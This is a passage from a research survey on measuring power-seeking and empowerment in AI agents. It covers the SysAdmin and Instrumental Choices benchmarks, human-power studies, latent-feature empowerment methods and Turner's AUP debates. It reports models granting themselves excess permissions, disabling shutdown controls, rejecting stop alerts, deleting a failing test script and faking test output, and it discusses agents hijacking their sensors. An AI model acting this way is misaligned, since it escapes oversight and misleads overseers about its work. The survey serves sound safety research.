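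Newer benchmarks use working computer systems. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven language models administration jobs on a Linux machine. It defined the minimum resources and permissions each job required, and counted only what went beyond that minimum as power-seeking. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account exceeds the minimum if it also gives itself unrestricted access. The benchmark covers five categories of power-seeking: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment, and concealment. Another language model, acting as judge, flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them.

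In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team without approval or disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. For their main scores, they used fixed checks on the files and settings, rather than a judge, to determine whether the agent took the shortcut. After two manual corrections, they found that ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs. Making the official route impossible raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

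The credits example also shows why a purely physical description may not be enough. The same transfer is routine with the finance department's approval and a violation without it. An evaluator needs the concept of permission to tell the two cases apart.

Two other projects deal with power among people. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) defines power as a person's capacity to obtain the outcomes they want, and divides it into eight domains: attention, epistemic authority (whose information people trust), health, legal standing, physical control, rank, status and wealth. A person loses power if their capacity in at least one domain is lastingly reduced. Being outperformed does not count, and neither does a loss that would require some further event. Language models wrote 576 requests for help to fit these definitions. As a check, a separate model judged from the text alone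 whether each request in a sample was for gaining power, reducing someone else's, or taking it from them, and was right for 94% of them.

The 24 models in the study refused to help take power from an individual in 13.8% of cases and from a whole society in 41.3%. A count of the outcomes open to the user would not reflect this distinction, because the user might gain the same number of options in both cases.

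*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss that measures of people's options may miss altogether. It defines a conversation with an AI assistant as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic, or their actions less consistent with their values. For example, a person who wants to protect a forest might let an assistant draft a public comment that misrepresents their view. They could still have written their own comment, so they have lost no ability, but their action no longer expresses what they value.

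A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm. They had a language model rate this potential in 1.5 million conversations, after an initial screening, as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated the potential for distorted beliefs severe in 0.076% of conversations, more often than for either of the other two harms.

### Gaps, vague boundaries and disagreement

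Lists like these are incomplete. The four sources of power in MACHIAVELLI include no separate category for knowledge or legal rights, so Martorell and colleagues added both. Sharma and colleagues say their list of factors that make disempowerment more likely, such as emotional attachment to the assistant, is not exhaustive. Heitzig and Potham prefer to count any condition a person might want, partly because it is difficult to list the fundamental human capabilities.

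Krakovna answers that a broad sample may be enough, and Barnett's point about tolerance for error supports her. Heitzig and Potham do not entirely avoid human concepts either. They hope to derive the set of possible goals from how large language models represent typical human goals, so human concepts would still enter through a learned model.

Even a concept on the list can have a vague boundary. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include evading oversight and resisting termination. During some tasks, they sent the model a security alert with the correct verification code, telling it to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation. They classified the refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, and Opus 4.6 had a power-seeking rate of only 1.0%. Either classification is defensible, since a careful administrator might also distrust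 an unexpected message, but the choice greatly changes the result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the same study, at 5.6%, and often began the next job in the queue without instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute part of that rate to hallucination. Whether that part should count as power-seeking depends on whether power-seeking requires intent.

Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting contested categories separately, as Azarm and colleagues did, or by recording only observable actions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did the latter, labelling shortcuts without implying why a model took them. Researchers still have to decide what counts, but they do so before the experiment, in code that others can read.

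People also disagree about how to apply a concept. When Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers, they discarded examples on which annotators had reached no consensus, so the classifiers learned nothing from the hardest cases. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model could rate a conversation "mild" where a person chose "moderate" and still count as agreeing. Several of the study's results depend on the distinction between those two levels.

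Users may disagree with the researchers. They gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval can conflict with people's deeper values, but they concede that some people may really want to defer to an assistant. Armstrong observes that people with different values can agree on what has little impact. That is somewhat reassuring for side effects like broken vases, but less so for a concept such as authenticity, where people disagree about the values themselves.

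The most serious gap is a form of control that nobody has named. Researchers find some of these forms by reading what agents did. Azarm and colleagues were looking for power-seeking and also found that GPT-5.2 had deleted a test script it couldn't pass, and that GPT-5 mini had written a fake program to imitate the output a test expected. They added a category for such behaviour.

People can also extend concepts to cover new circumstances, as Kaj Sotala argued in the discussion of TurnTrout's essay. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. Nobody needed a more precise rule until aeroplanes arrived. Congress then made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. In Sotala's view, people settled the question by considering what they already valued, such as travelling without asking every landowner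 for permission. But everyone could see the aeroplanes, and evaluators may not realise that their list needs another entry if an agent gains a kind of control they can neither perceive nor describe.

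## The case for the agent's own learned features

Learned features might capture kinds of control that no list of human concepts includes. But only one argument for learned features requires that they come from the agent being measured. The others apply equally to features from a separate encoder, which most researchers have used.

### What learned features offer

An agent can base its actions only on distinctions it represents. Suppose the server program's latent features are the same whether or not the backups exist. The program chooses its actions from those features alone, so it behaves the same way in both cases. It can't check whether a deletion worked, or delete the backups again if an engineer restores them. A score that includes control over the backups would then overstate what the program can deliberately pursue.

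The argument doesn't cover accidents. The same program could erase the backups while freeing disk space, so an evaluator who worries about damage has to count outcomes that the program doesn't represent.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, make an argument close to the steering argument, though they don't present it as a claim about measurement. They ask what an agent needs to represent in order to maximise its own empowerment, and divide the state into three parts. The agent's actions can change $y$. They can't change $w$, but $w$ affects what the actions do to $y$. The third part, $e$, has no connection with either. On the server, $y$ might be the backups, $w$ a lock that only an engineer can open, and $e$ the weather outside.

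They prove that an agent can reach its maximum empowerment while ignoring $e$. The weather reveals nothing about what the agent did, and reacting to it doesn't widen the range of futures the agent can bring about. Other policies may reach the same maximum and still react to the weather, so the full result assumes that the agent uses no more information than it needs. The theorem therefore shows what an agent can ignore without losing empowerment, whereas the steering argument relies on the reverse, that an agent can't respond to a distinction it lacks. That follows directly from how a policy works.

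Bastankhah and colleagues added irrelevant noise to three simulated environments. The learned features varied about a thousand times more with the real state than with the noise. In one, a maze, a linear formula recovered the agent's position from the features almost perfectly.

A learned description may also cover things that no designer thought to list. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, note that there tend to be more side effects than a designer can list. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, connect this to the frame problem, an old problem in AI. Each action has many effects, and designers can't write a separate penalty for every bad one. They can tell a factory robot to assemble widgets, but they can't list everything in the factory that it should leave intact. Both papers are about penalties for damage, but a designer's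 list of outcomes for a power measure would have the same gaps.

Learned descriptions have gaps too. An encoder keeps whatever information helps with its training objective, and a missing backup file may not affect that objective.

The most practical argument is that learned features can reduce the amount of computation needed. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and slight noise makes almost every image unique. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, argue that estimating empowerment directly from such outcomes takes too much experience. Their earlier method compared thousands of slightly different policies, each needing many trials. A simulator could supply the trials, but learning to simulate detailed, random observations is hard. Predicting a short latent description is much easier. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about reachability,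 where the number of pairs of states grows with the square of the number of states, so a billion states would give a billion billion pairs.

Other researchers use learned features without arguing that they are the right basis for measuring power. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses them to build assistants for more complex environments. *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses them to help simulated robots ignore moving backgrounds.

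### Computing empowerment in a latent space

The basic calculation has three steps:

1. An encoder turns each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent description.
2. A model learns how actions affect later latent descriptions.
3. An estimator works out how much information those later descriptions carry about the actions.

The last step compares the probability of a later description given the action with its probability when the action is unknown. Suppose the server program chooses equally often among four actions, each of which always leads to a different result. Knowing the action raises the probability of its result from 1/4 to 1, which gives $\log_2(1 \div \tfrac14) = 2$ bits of information. Averaging such logarithms over actions and results gives the mutual information.

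Levy and colleagues apply this to skills, which are labels that each select a sequence of actions. They train two networks to produce latent descriptions of the outcome. One predicts the description from the starting state $s_0$ and the actions $a$, and the other encodes the state $s_n$ that the actions actually led to. If $K$ is the skill and $L_n$ the predicted description, the score for a set of skills is

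$$J = I(K; L_n) - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{predict}}(\ell_n \mid s_0, a)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{encode}}(\ell_n \mid s_0, s_n)\big)\big].$$

The first term is high when different skills have different predicted descriptions. The second penalises disagreement between the networks, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far their probability distributions differ.

The penalty stops the score from counting the same outcome twice. For example, the server program could delete the backups and then wait, or wait and then delete them. The first network might give these sequences different descriptions, which would count as two skills. But both end in the same state, so the second network has to spread its probability over both descriptions. Its output then differs from the first network's, which lowers the score.

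The latent model supplies most of the data for the first term, and recorded experience can supply most of the data for the second. Under certain conditions, the set of skills that maximises $J$ also maximises the information between skills and real states. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that one of these conditions is less realistic for large sets of skills.

The tests used small worlds with a lot of randomness. In one, an agent can carry an object around a room, but every action also sends the agent to the matching position in one of four rooms, chosen at random. The agent can control its position within a room but not which room it is in. The method learned about 5,400 distinct skills in this world. An earlier method learned about 6,000 when it had access to a perfect simulator, but only about 6 when it had to learn its own.

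A version with a different latent model learned only about 11. Its training didn't require the encoder to describe different outcomes differently, so whether it did depended largely on its random initial settings. All these figures come from the states in which the skills ended, not from the latent descriptions, so they show that the choice of encoder affected how much control the agent actually learned.

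The method has a short horizon, because each skill fixes its actions in advance and can't react to what happens on the way.

Myers and colleagues estimate a person's empowerment so that an assistant can increase it. They train three encoders. One, $\phi$, describes the situation together with the assistant's action $a^R$ and the person's action $a^H$. Another, $\phi'$, leaves out the person's action, and $\psi$ describes a later state $s^+$. Training is contrastive: the descriptions of a situation and of a state that really followed it should match, and those of unrelated pairs should not. The difference between two matches then estimates how much the person's action affected the outcome:

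$$\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(s^+) \approx \log\frac{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R)} + \text{constant}.$$

The unknown constant doesn't matter to an assistant that only needs to find better situations, but it means the estimate can't be used as an absolute score in bits. The method also measures the effect of the person's current behaviour, not the maximum they could achieve. Someone who always does the same thing in a given situation scores zero there, however many options they have.

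Myers and colleagues compared their assistant with AvE, Du and colleagues' method, which moves blocks out of a person's way. The two did about equally well with two blocks, but with more blocks AvE did worse than a helper that acted at random. In a cramped kitchen in the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*, their assistant and a simulated human partner scored 91, compared with 69 for a random helper and 5 for AvE. The learned features were therefore good enough to guide an assistant, but game scores don't show how accurately the features measured anyone's power.

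Neither method uses the features that the measured agent's choices depend on. Levy and colleagues train separate networks for the measurement, and Myers and colleagues use encoders that are not part of the person being measured. The results therefore support the argument from computation but do not test the argument from steering.

An evaluator who recorded an agent's own features would also have to choose which kind to use. Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish forward features, which group states by what the agent can do next, from backward features, which group states by how the agent could have got there. If chance determines whether a door is locked, the agent reaches the locked and open states in the same way, so they have the same backward features. Their forward features differ because the agent has more options when the door is open.

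Outcomes need to be described with backward features. In a small example, an agent can move to either of two places that offer the same future, so their forward features are identical. When Bastankhah and colleagues merged the two places in the description of outcomes as well, empowerment fell from 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit) to 0. An evaluator who described outcomes with forward features would therefore conclude that the agent had no choice.

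### When control selects the features

InfoPower, the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, trains its encoder to keep information that reveals which action the robot has just taken. It also rewards the robot's policy for the same quantity,

$$I(A_{t-1}; L_t \mid L_{t-1}),$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the last action and $L_t$ is the present latent description. This suits its purpose. In simulated control tasks with distracting videos in the background, InfoPower earned up to 20% more reward than earlier methods. As a way to measure power, however, it would be circular, because control would select the features and the features would then determine how much control the agent appears to have.

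In theory, this circularity can't add control that the agent lacks, because no encoding of real outcomes can raise empowerment above its value for the full observations. Problems arise when the encoder lacks the capacity to keep all the information in those observations.

Suppose the server program can save the log in any of four formats and can also keep or delete the backups, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. An encoder that has room for only one of these facts, and whose objective is to maximise measured control, will record the format (2 bits) rather than the backups (1 bit). If the program then loses access to the backups, its true empowerment drops from 3 bits to 2, but the measured score stays at 2. Selecting features for control favours whatever an agent can vary in the most ways, which may not be what people care about.

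InfoPower partly avoids this because its encoder must also predict the task's reward, so it keeps information about things that matter to the task, even some that the robot can't influence. A power measure has no single reward for an encoder to predict.

Learned estimates can also go wrong in ways that the theoretical limit doesn't rule out. Levy and colleagues warn that training on a large set of skills may inflate the score by counting redundant skills as distinct, even though this makes their two networks disagree somewhat. To guard against this, they train a fresh latent model before deciding how many skills to include. Myers and colleagues caution that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit the measure instead of helping. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that alternately training InfoPower's encoder and policy reaches a solution that is only locally best, so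 runs with different starting points could produce different features and scores.

Bastankhah and colleagues discuss another circular problem, in how an agent gathers data. With some older methods, an agent learns features that ignore irrelevant details only if the policy that collected its data already ignored them. They argue that maximising empowerment avoids this problem because it specifies how the agent should explore and what its features should keep. But it still defines relevance as relevance to control. They also prove that in some environments even the forward and backward features together don't capture everything relevant to control. Their guarantee that nothing is lost requires, among other things, that the relevant dynamics be deterministic.

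An evaluator can avoid much of the circularity by training an encoder for some other purpose and freezing it before the measurement begins. The encoder may still omit something important, but the features it keeps won't depend on what the measured agent can control.

### One learned number in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues used an encoder of this kind to apply AUP to SafeLife, a benchmark by Wainwright and Eckersley. SafeLife builds on the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells.

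The grid also contains green patterns, which have no effect on the agent's reward. Many are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to single out green cells during training, because the agent should learn to avoid side effects in general.

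Turner and colleagues proceeded in three stages:

1. An agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, then learned to reduce each game screen to a single number.
2. This number became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total auxiliary reward an agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
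3. In most tasks, a new agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on the real task. Its reward was $R(s,a) - \lambda\,|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)|$, where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The agent thus received a penalty whenever an action changed its ability to raise or lower the encoder's number, which nobody had chosen for its meaning.

The encoder was separate from the agent's policy network. It compressed reduced images of the screen, while the policy used the game's internal description of the grid and never received the number the encoder produced. The experiment therefore did not test the agent's own latent features.

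The main baseline was an agent trained without any penalty using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. A cruder alternative penalised every cell that differed from its starting state. To test whether the encoder mattered, Turner and colleagues also replaced it with a random projection, which adds up the pixels with random weights. The table gives side effects as a percentage of the PPO agent's.

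| Task | Learned encoder | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | No better than DQN without a penalty |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Slightly worse than the encoder |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |

In the last task, the agent with the learned encoder also earned 11% more reward than the PPO agent. The crude penalty usually prevented the agent from earning any reward there, because the grid keeps changing by itself. That penalty did better than AUP on side effects in two of the other tasks, where the agent caused most changes to the grid. AUP earned less reward than PPO in the task with many green cells.

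The learned encoder did better than the random projection in every task, which suggests its structure helped. Yet a random sum of pixels removed almost half of the side effects in the last task. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any one goal can reveal the damage. If so, more of the benefit came from preserving the ability to pursue some goal than from what the encoder had learned about the grid.

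Turner and colleagues tried encoders that described a grid with 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Larger encoders generally led to more side effects, probably because their auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. But when every episode took place in a new grid, 16 numbers could reduce side effects substantially without reducing reward. A single number may be too little to describe so many different grids. Most of the other tests used only eight grids at a time and evaluated the agents on the grids they had trained on. The results varied from one set of grids to another.

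### Any goal a person might have

Heitzig and Potham want to use learned features to measure people's power. They count any condition that someone might want as a possible goal, rather than having an AI system infer what a particular person wants, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. Every state in the system's model of the world must satisfy at least one goal.

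They describe the information this requires as mostly "structural" rather than semantic. The system needs to know which states are possible, what people can do, and how likely each action is to lead to each state, but not why anyone would prefer one state to another. The model of human behaviour is an exception, since it includes habits, social norms and people's expectations of one another.

Heitzig and Potham expect their simple definition of a goal to make it easier to derive the list of goals from a language model's latent features. Training would mostly need statistics about human goals rather than data about each individual, which they think should reduce the risk from mistaken models of what people want. The features would still belong to an AI system rather than to the people whose power it measures, so the steering argument doesn't support using them.

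In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) placed a simulated person behind a locked door in a small grid and counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, a robot that tried to increase the person's power fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without knowledge of the person's actual goal. Because a designer had named the possible goals, the test doesn't show whether learned features can supply a suitable list.

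A world model's level of detail affects measured power even if the model is accurate. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham reject making each state a goal in complex environments, partly because such goals would work poorly when the model becomes more detailed. Suppose a model contains only two outcomes, keeping the backups and deleting them, and a person can choose either. They have 1 bit of power and would lose all of it if either option disappeared. A more detailed model distinguishes seven folders in which the person can keep the backups, which makes eight outcomes and 3 bits. Losing the ability to delete the backups now reduces their power by only $\log_2 8 - \log_2 7 \approx 0.19$ bits, while losing the ability to keep them reduces it by all 3.

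In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham write that their approach could fail through a poor choice of which details to include in the world model, errors in training it, or errors in choosing the goals. Any of these could produce what they call "wishful thinking". For example, if the model omits the lock on a door, people would be counted as able to leave a room when they can't. Heitzig and Potham also expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, so they make the AI system more likely to choose higher-scoring actions rather than having it always choose the highest-scoring one.

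## The case for doing without a description of states

Turner's early work on AUP tried to avoid choosing between human concepts and learned features by not describing states of the world. He reasoned that designers need a penalty for impact mainly in case they fail to give a machine the right values. If the penalty relies on the same understanding of human values, both may fail together. He therefore wanted a measure that uses no information about human preferences and doesn't depend on how anyone represents the world.

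### Goals over actions and observations

Turner first proposed AUP in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats. An observation is whatever the agent's sensors deliver, such as the pixels of a camera image, and a history is the sequence of actions and observations. Each auxiliary goal $u$ assigns values to histories. In simplified form, the penalty is the one used in SafeLife, with the history $h$ in place of the state and a sum over all the goals:

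$$\mathrm{Penalty}(h,a) = \sum_{u \in U} \big|\,Q_u(h,a) - Q_u(h,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

Here $U$ is the set of auxiliary goals, $\varnothing$ again means doing nothing, and $Q_u(h,a)$ is the highest expected value of $u$ that the agent could achieve by taking action $a$ and then pursuing $u$. Gains in ability count as much as losses. The agent needs a model that predicts its observations, but nobody has to specify which objects in the world cause them.

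Turner expected almost any random set of goals to work, because very different goals need the same means. For example, suppose the server program's only sensor is a display with eight possible readings, one of them blank. The program can produce any reading, but if it loses access to the server, the display stays blank. Each auxiliary goal gives every reading a random value between 0 and 1, and only the final reading counts.

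Blank is the best reading under one goal in eight. The loss of access shows up under the other seven, and the average loss over all goals is $\tfrac89 - \tfrac12 \approx 0.39$. The chance that the loss shows up under none of five random goals is 1 in 32,768. Gains show up too. If the program could at first produce only two of the readings and then gained the other six, the change would show up under three quarters of random goals.

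AUP thus relies on the tendency that the theorems about power describe. Turner wanted to use it to detect when an agent gains power. He also considered using a single auxiliary goal, worth 1 while the agent is active and 0 otherwise. Krakovna agreed that her objection about air molecules doesn't apply to that goal, because it isn't drawn at random.

Some sets of goals fail. One reader of the proposal imagined an infinite set of goals that all reward intact vases and flowerpots, in a world where every vase and flowerpot is broken beyond repair. The agent can't achieve any of these goals, so no action changes the penalty. Turner accepted the example but still expected many finite sets to work in the real world, as long as their values weren't always zero.

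### The contrast with relative reachability

AUP needs only the predictive model, but Turner wrote that relative reachability, the penalty of Krakovna and colleagues, "isn't ontology-agnostic". To apply it outside a toy world, he argued, an agent would have to use an ontology fixed in advance to infer possible states of the world from its observations. It would also have to work out which states it could reach, how different they are, and which matter. If the agent later came to describe the world in other terms, it might have to redo much of this work.

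One of his examples shows how the two penalties can disagree. A person in a room can permanently paint part of a wall yellow, but only now. They can also wreck their surroundings, now or at any later time. Suppose that if they do nothing now, they can still reach 100 states, all with the wall unpainted, 50 with the surroundings intact and 50 with them wrecked. Painting the wall makes all 100 unreachable, while wrecking the surroundings removes only the 50 intact ones. Relative reachability therefore penalises painting the wall twice as much as wrecking the surroundings.

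Turner suggested that auxiliary goals under AUP could add up the pixels of the agent's camera image with random weights. Even if a goal gave yellow a low value, the agent could look at another part of the room, so yellow paint would hardly change what it could achieve.

Rohin Shah replied that relative reachability could get the same benefit from a feature map. If the map ignores the colour of the wall, painting it incurs no penalty, but wrecking the surroundings still incurs one. He thought the two methods were more alike than Turner believed, and that Turner's arguments about power would also apply to a reachability penalty that counted gains. AUP's advantage in this example comes from using goals that ignore most details. A goal that gave every exact state its own random value would be affected by the paint too.

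### Why events matter to people

Turner also argues, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, that an event matters to someone because it changes how well they can get what they want, not because objects moved or changed. Rearranging stars that we can never reach would change the state of the universe enormously but make no difference to us. In a later essay, he adds that a flood in a forest reduces a deer's chances of survival and improves a fish's, though the physical change is the same for both.

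Turner supports the theory with two thought experiments about changes of ontology. In the first, readers imagine getting a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. He predicts that it would feel just as important as it does now. In the second, someone learns that the world consists of particles and concludes that love can't exist. He argues that if people judged importance by comparing states in a fixed ontology, such a crisis shouldn't disrupt their judgements. But he remembers being unsure what was a big deal during a crisis of his own, and says that his sense of importance returned to normal afterwards.

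This evidence is thin because it rests on introspection. In the bonus example, someone who knows nothing about atoms also still has the relevant concept, money. Turner concedes that a person's ontology must be able to represent what they care about, which an ontology with only one state could not do.

Kaj Sotala suggested where such an ontology might come from. Money fifty steps in front of you and money fifty steps behind you are different states, but you can get the money in either, so you learn the single concept "within reach". Moving the money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri changes nothing for you, because both places are "out of reach". On this view, people group states by what they can get from them. They still have feature maps, and attainable value explains those maps.

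The theory doesn't specify how to build a safe machine. When Issa Rice objected that an AI system would need to understand human values to apply it, Turner answered that the theory was descriptive and that he had not yet discussed what to implement. The theory concerns a person's ability to achieve their own goals, while AUP measures the agent's ability to achieve substitute goals, so the two can give different results. For example, AUP penalises an agent for connecting to the internet because this greatly increases what the agent can do, even if nobody else considers it important.

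John Wentworth, another participant in the discussion, showed why building the theory directly into a machine would be risky. People can value things that exist only in their own model of the world. For example, someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. A machine that protects this person's *expected* success can deceive them about the ghosts. If the machine protects their *actual* success instead, it is unclear what success means, since there are no ghosts.

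Turner agreed and added a worse case. A machine could distract a person who is about to realise they are driving off a cliff, which would keep their estimate of their prospects high. He said AUP tries to avoid such problems by penalising behaviour that would take away people's power, without trying to increase that power.

### Does the method need a humanlike state after all?

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, had assumed that if AUP worked, it would be because some of its auxiliary goals reward the agent based on a sensible estimate of the state of the world in a humanlike ontology. He later stopped assuming this but still considered it a reasonable way to test the method. The display example shows that the assumption isn't necessary for detecting a large loss of control, since assigning random values to meaningless readings is enough. It doesn't show whether AUP can also detect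 a particular loss that people care about.

Krakovna was unsure how a penalty could avoid depending on the state. Shah explained that it does depend on the state, because an agent that has taken over the world can achieve far more goals and would incur a large penalty. Turner claimed that one can describe AUP's main effect, keeping agents from gaining power, without mentioning states. He compared AUP to a calculator, whose output depends on the physical state of the solar system although the calculation isn't *about* the solar system. In reply to Krakovna's argument about irrelevant factors, he said that the version of AUP he proposed for the real world doesn't reward states, so different arrangements of air molecules would not by themselves change the agent's behaviour.

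Turner later proved a result that gives his view some support. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, anyone who knows the best achievable value of every reward function from every state can reconstruct which states lead to which. Describing the world by achievable values therefore gives the same information as describing it by states. Renaming the states or adding an action that duplicates another makes no substantive difference.

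However, splitting one state into two does make a difference. In Krakovna's example, an agent can paint a green vase blue or break any vase, and can undo neither. If random goals distinguish only "vase" from "no vase", painting leaves both outcomes available and the agent loses nothing. If they also distinguish green from blue, painting reduces the number of available outcomes from three to two, and the average achievable value from 3/4 to 2/3.

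She concluded that AUP gives stable results only if designers define its goals on the coarsest description of states that still separates everything people value differently. Adding detail that the goals ignore then doesn't change the results. Relative reachability is stable under the same condition, if its targets can be groups of states. But designers can't find this description without knowing what people value, and Turner wanted to do without that information.

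The same disagreement arose over Armstrong's bucket of water. Turner replied that kicking the bucket into the pool would change the agent's ability to achieve most auxiliary goals, so the agent would walk around it, at no real risk. This doesn't answer Armstrong's point that a useful robot must sometimes kick the bucket. But Turner said the deeper disagreement was about what such a measure should achieve. He wanted to stop an agent from taking so much power that people could no longer get it to do what they want, and AUP could do that even if it failed to protect the bathwater.

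This narrower aim may make an agent less useful. Shah doubted that a value-agnostic measure could prevent every catastrophe and still be useful. Similarly, Turner tentatively suggested that a designer might have to give up one of large effects, independence from an ontology, or independence from assumptions about values. He expected AUP to allow small good effects without an ontology, but an agent that could safely have large good effects might need one.

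### What the goals may depend on

Turner's later work on power-seeking raises a more basic difficulty. He found that optimal agents don't tend to seek power if their goals can depend on the full history of actions and observations. The tendency is strong if goals can depend only on the history of observations, and moderate if they depend on states.

A program with two commands, 0 and 1, shows why. Its first command determines whether it stays connected to the server. Sending 1 keeps the connection, and sending 0 cuts it for good. The program then sends one more command. If it is still connected, the display shows the digit it sends. Otherwise, the display stays blank. There are four possible histories:

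- 1, then 1: the display shows 1.
- 1, then 0: the display shows 0.
- 0, then 1: the display is blank.
- 0, then 0: the display is blank.

If goals can depend on actions, each history has its own value. Swapping the values of histories that differ only in the first command turns any goal that favours staying connected into one that favours cutting the connection, and vice versa. This pairs each goal of one kind with a goal of the other, so exactly half of all goals favour each choice, ignoring ties.

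If goals can depend only on observations, the last two histories must have the same value because they look identical. The exchange would usually give them different values, so it no longer produces a permitted goal. Only three outcomes remain, and two of them require the connection. Staying connected is therefore best in four of the six possible rankings.

The difference grows if the program sends ten more commands after the first, each with its own reading on the display. The last column of the table shows how much, on average, cutting the connection would change what the program could achieve under one random goal. This is also AUP's average penalty per goal if sending 1 first counts as doing nothing.

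| What goals depend on | Outcomes with the connection | Outcomes without it | Rankings that favour staying connected | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% | 0.001 |
| Observations | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.50 |
| Final display only | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.33 |

For the penalties, each outcome has an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With $n$ outcomes on one side and $m$ on the other, the average difference between the two best values is

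$$\frac{2(n+m)}{n+m+1} - \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

The final display corresponds to Turner's case of goals over states. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward, only the states it settles into matter, and there are far fewer of these than there are paths to them.

The first row is a serious problem for using almost any random goals. After cutting the connection, the program can still send 1,024 different sequences of commands, and a random goal over full histories may reward any of them, even though the commands no longer affect the server. AUP would therefore hardly penalise a complete loss of control with goals of this kind, although they seem to assume the least about the world.

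Turner's pixel goals avoid this because they ignore actions. But ignoring actions is itself a feature map, because it reduces a full history to its observations. Keeping only the final state is another. Designers could instead keep full histories and give simple goals more weight, but how simple a goal is depends on the language they write it in.

Turner's counting argument also works only if rearranging one plausible goal yields another plausible goal. Allowing more goals can therefore strengthen the tendency to seek power or, as in the table's first row, remove it. Turner and Tadepalli's result for agents that aren't optimal also requires that changing an agent's goal can change its choice.

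### Who chooses the observations

Restricting goals to observations would still not provide a neutral vocabulary, because designers choose the sensors. Suppose the program's display has eight possible readings, and the backups are on another machine and don't affect it. The program can then delete the backups and still produce all eight readings, so the penalty is zero under every possible goal. If an engineer adds a light that shows whether the backups exist, the program can do the same things to the backups as before. But there are now 16 combinations of display and light, and deleting the backups makes half of them permanently unreachable. The penalty is then nonzero for half of all random goals, and the average loss over all goals is $\tfrac{16}{17} - \tfrac89 \approx 0.05$.

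Where designers place a sensor also matters. In Turner's example of the yellow wall, the paint has little effect because the agent can look elsewhere, but if the camera were fixed on the wall, the paint would change every later image. The camera's view also determines how much each object counts. If a goal gives each pixel an independent random weight centered on zero, an object's typical influence grows with the square root of its area in the image. A wall that fills 2,500 pixels would then have 25 times the influence of a warning light that fills four, although the light may matter far more to people.

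A further problem, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, is that an agent's easiest way to achieve a goal defined over observations may be to hijack its own sensor input. AUP would penalise an agent for acquiring the ability to do this, because that ability would make nearly every such goal easier to achieve. But an agent that could already write its own sensor readings could destroy much of its surroundings without a penalty, as long as it kept control of the input.

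## The case for translating between the two vocabularies

A penalty over sensor readings misses damage that no sensor shows, but an agent that predicts its sensors well may still represent that damage in its model of the world. Supporters of translation would therefore measure power using the states, actions and probabilities in the agent's model. A feature map $\varphi$ would translate the model's states into descriptions that people understand, and two outcomes would count as different only if their descriptions differ in some human concept.

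Nobody would then have to list every state of a company's computer systems by hand. Status lights, dead switches and worn spots on a disk would not affect the score, because no concept on the list depends on them.

An evaluator may be able to recover the agent's model of its environment without looking inside the agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover an environment's dynamics from the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals. If the agent is close to optimal according to its own model, a variant of the method recovers something like that model. But the recovered transition probabilities alone don't reveal which states have backups.

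### Ontology identification

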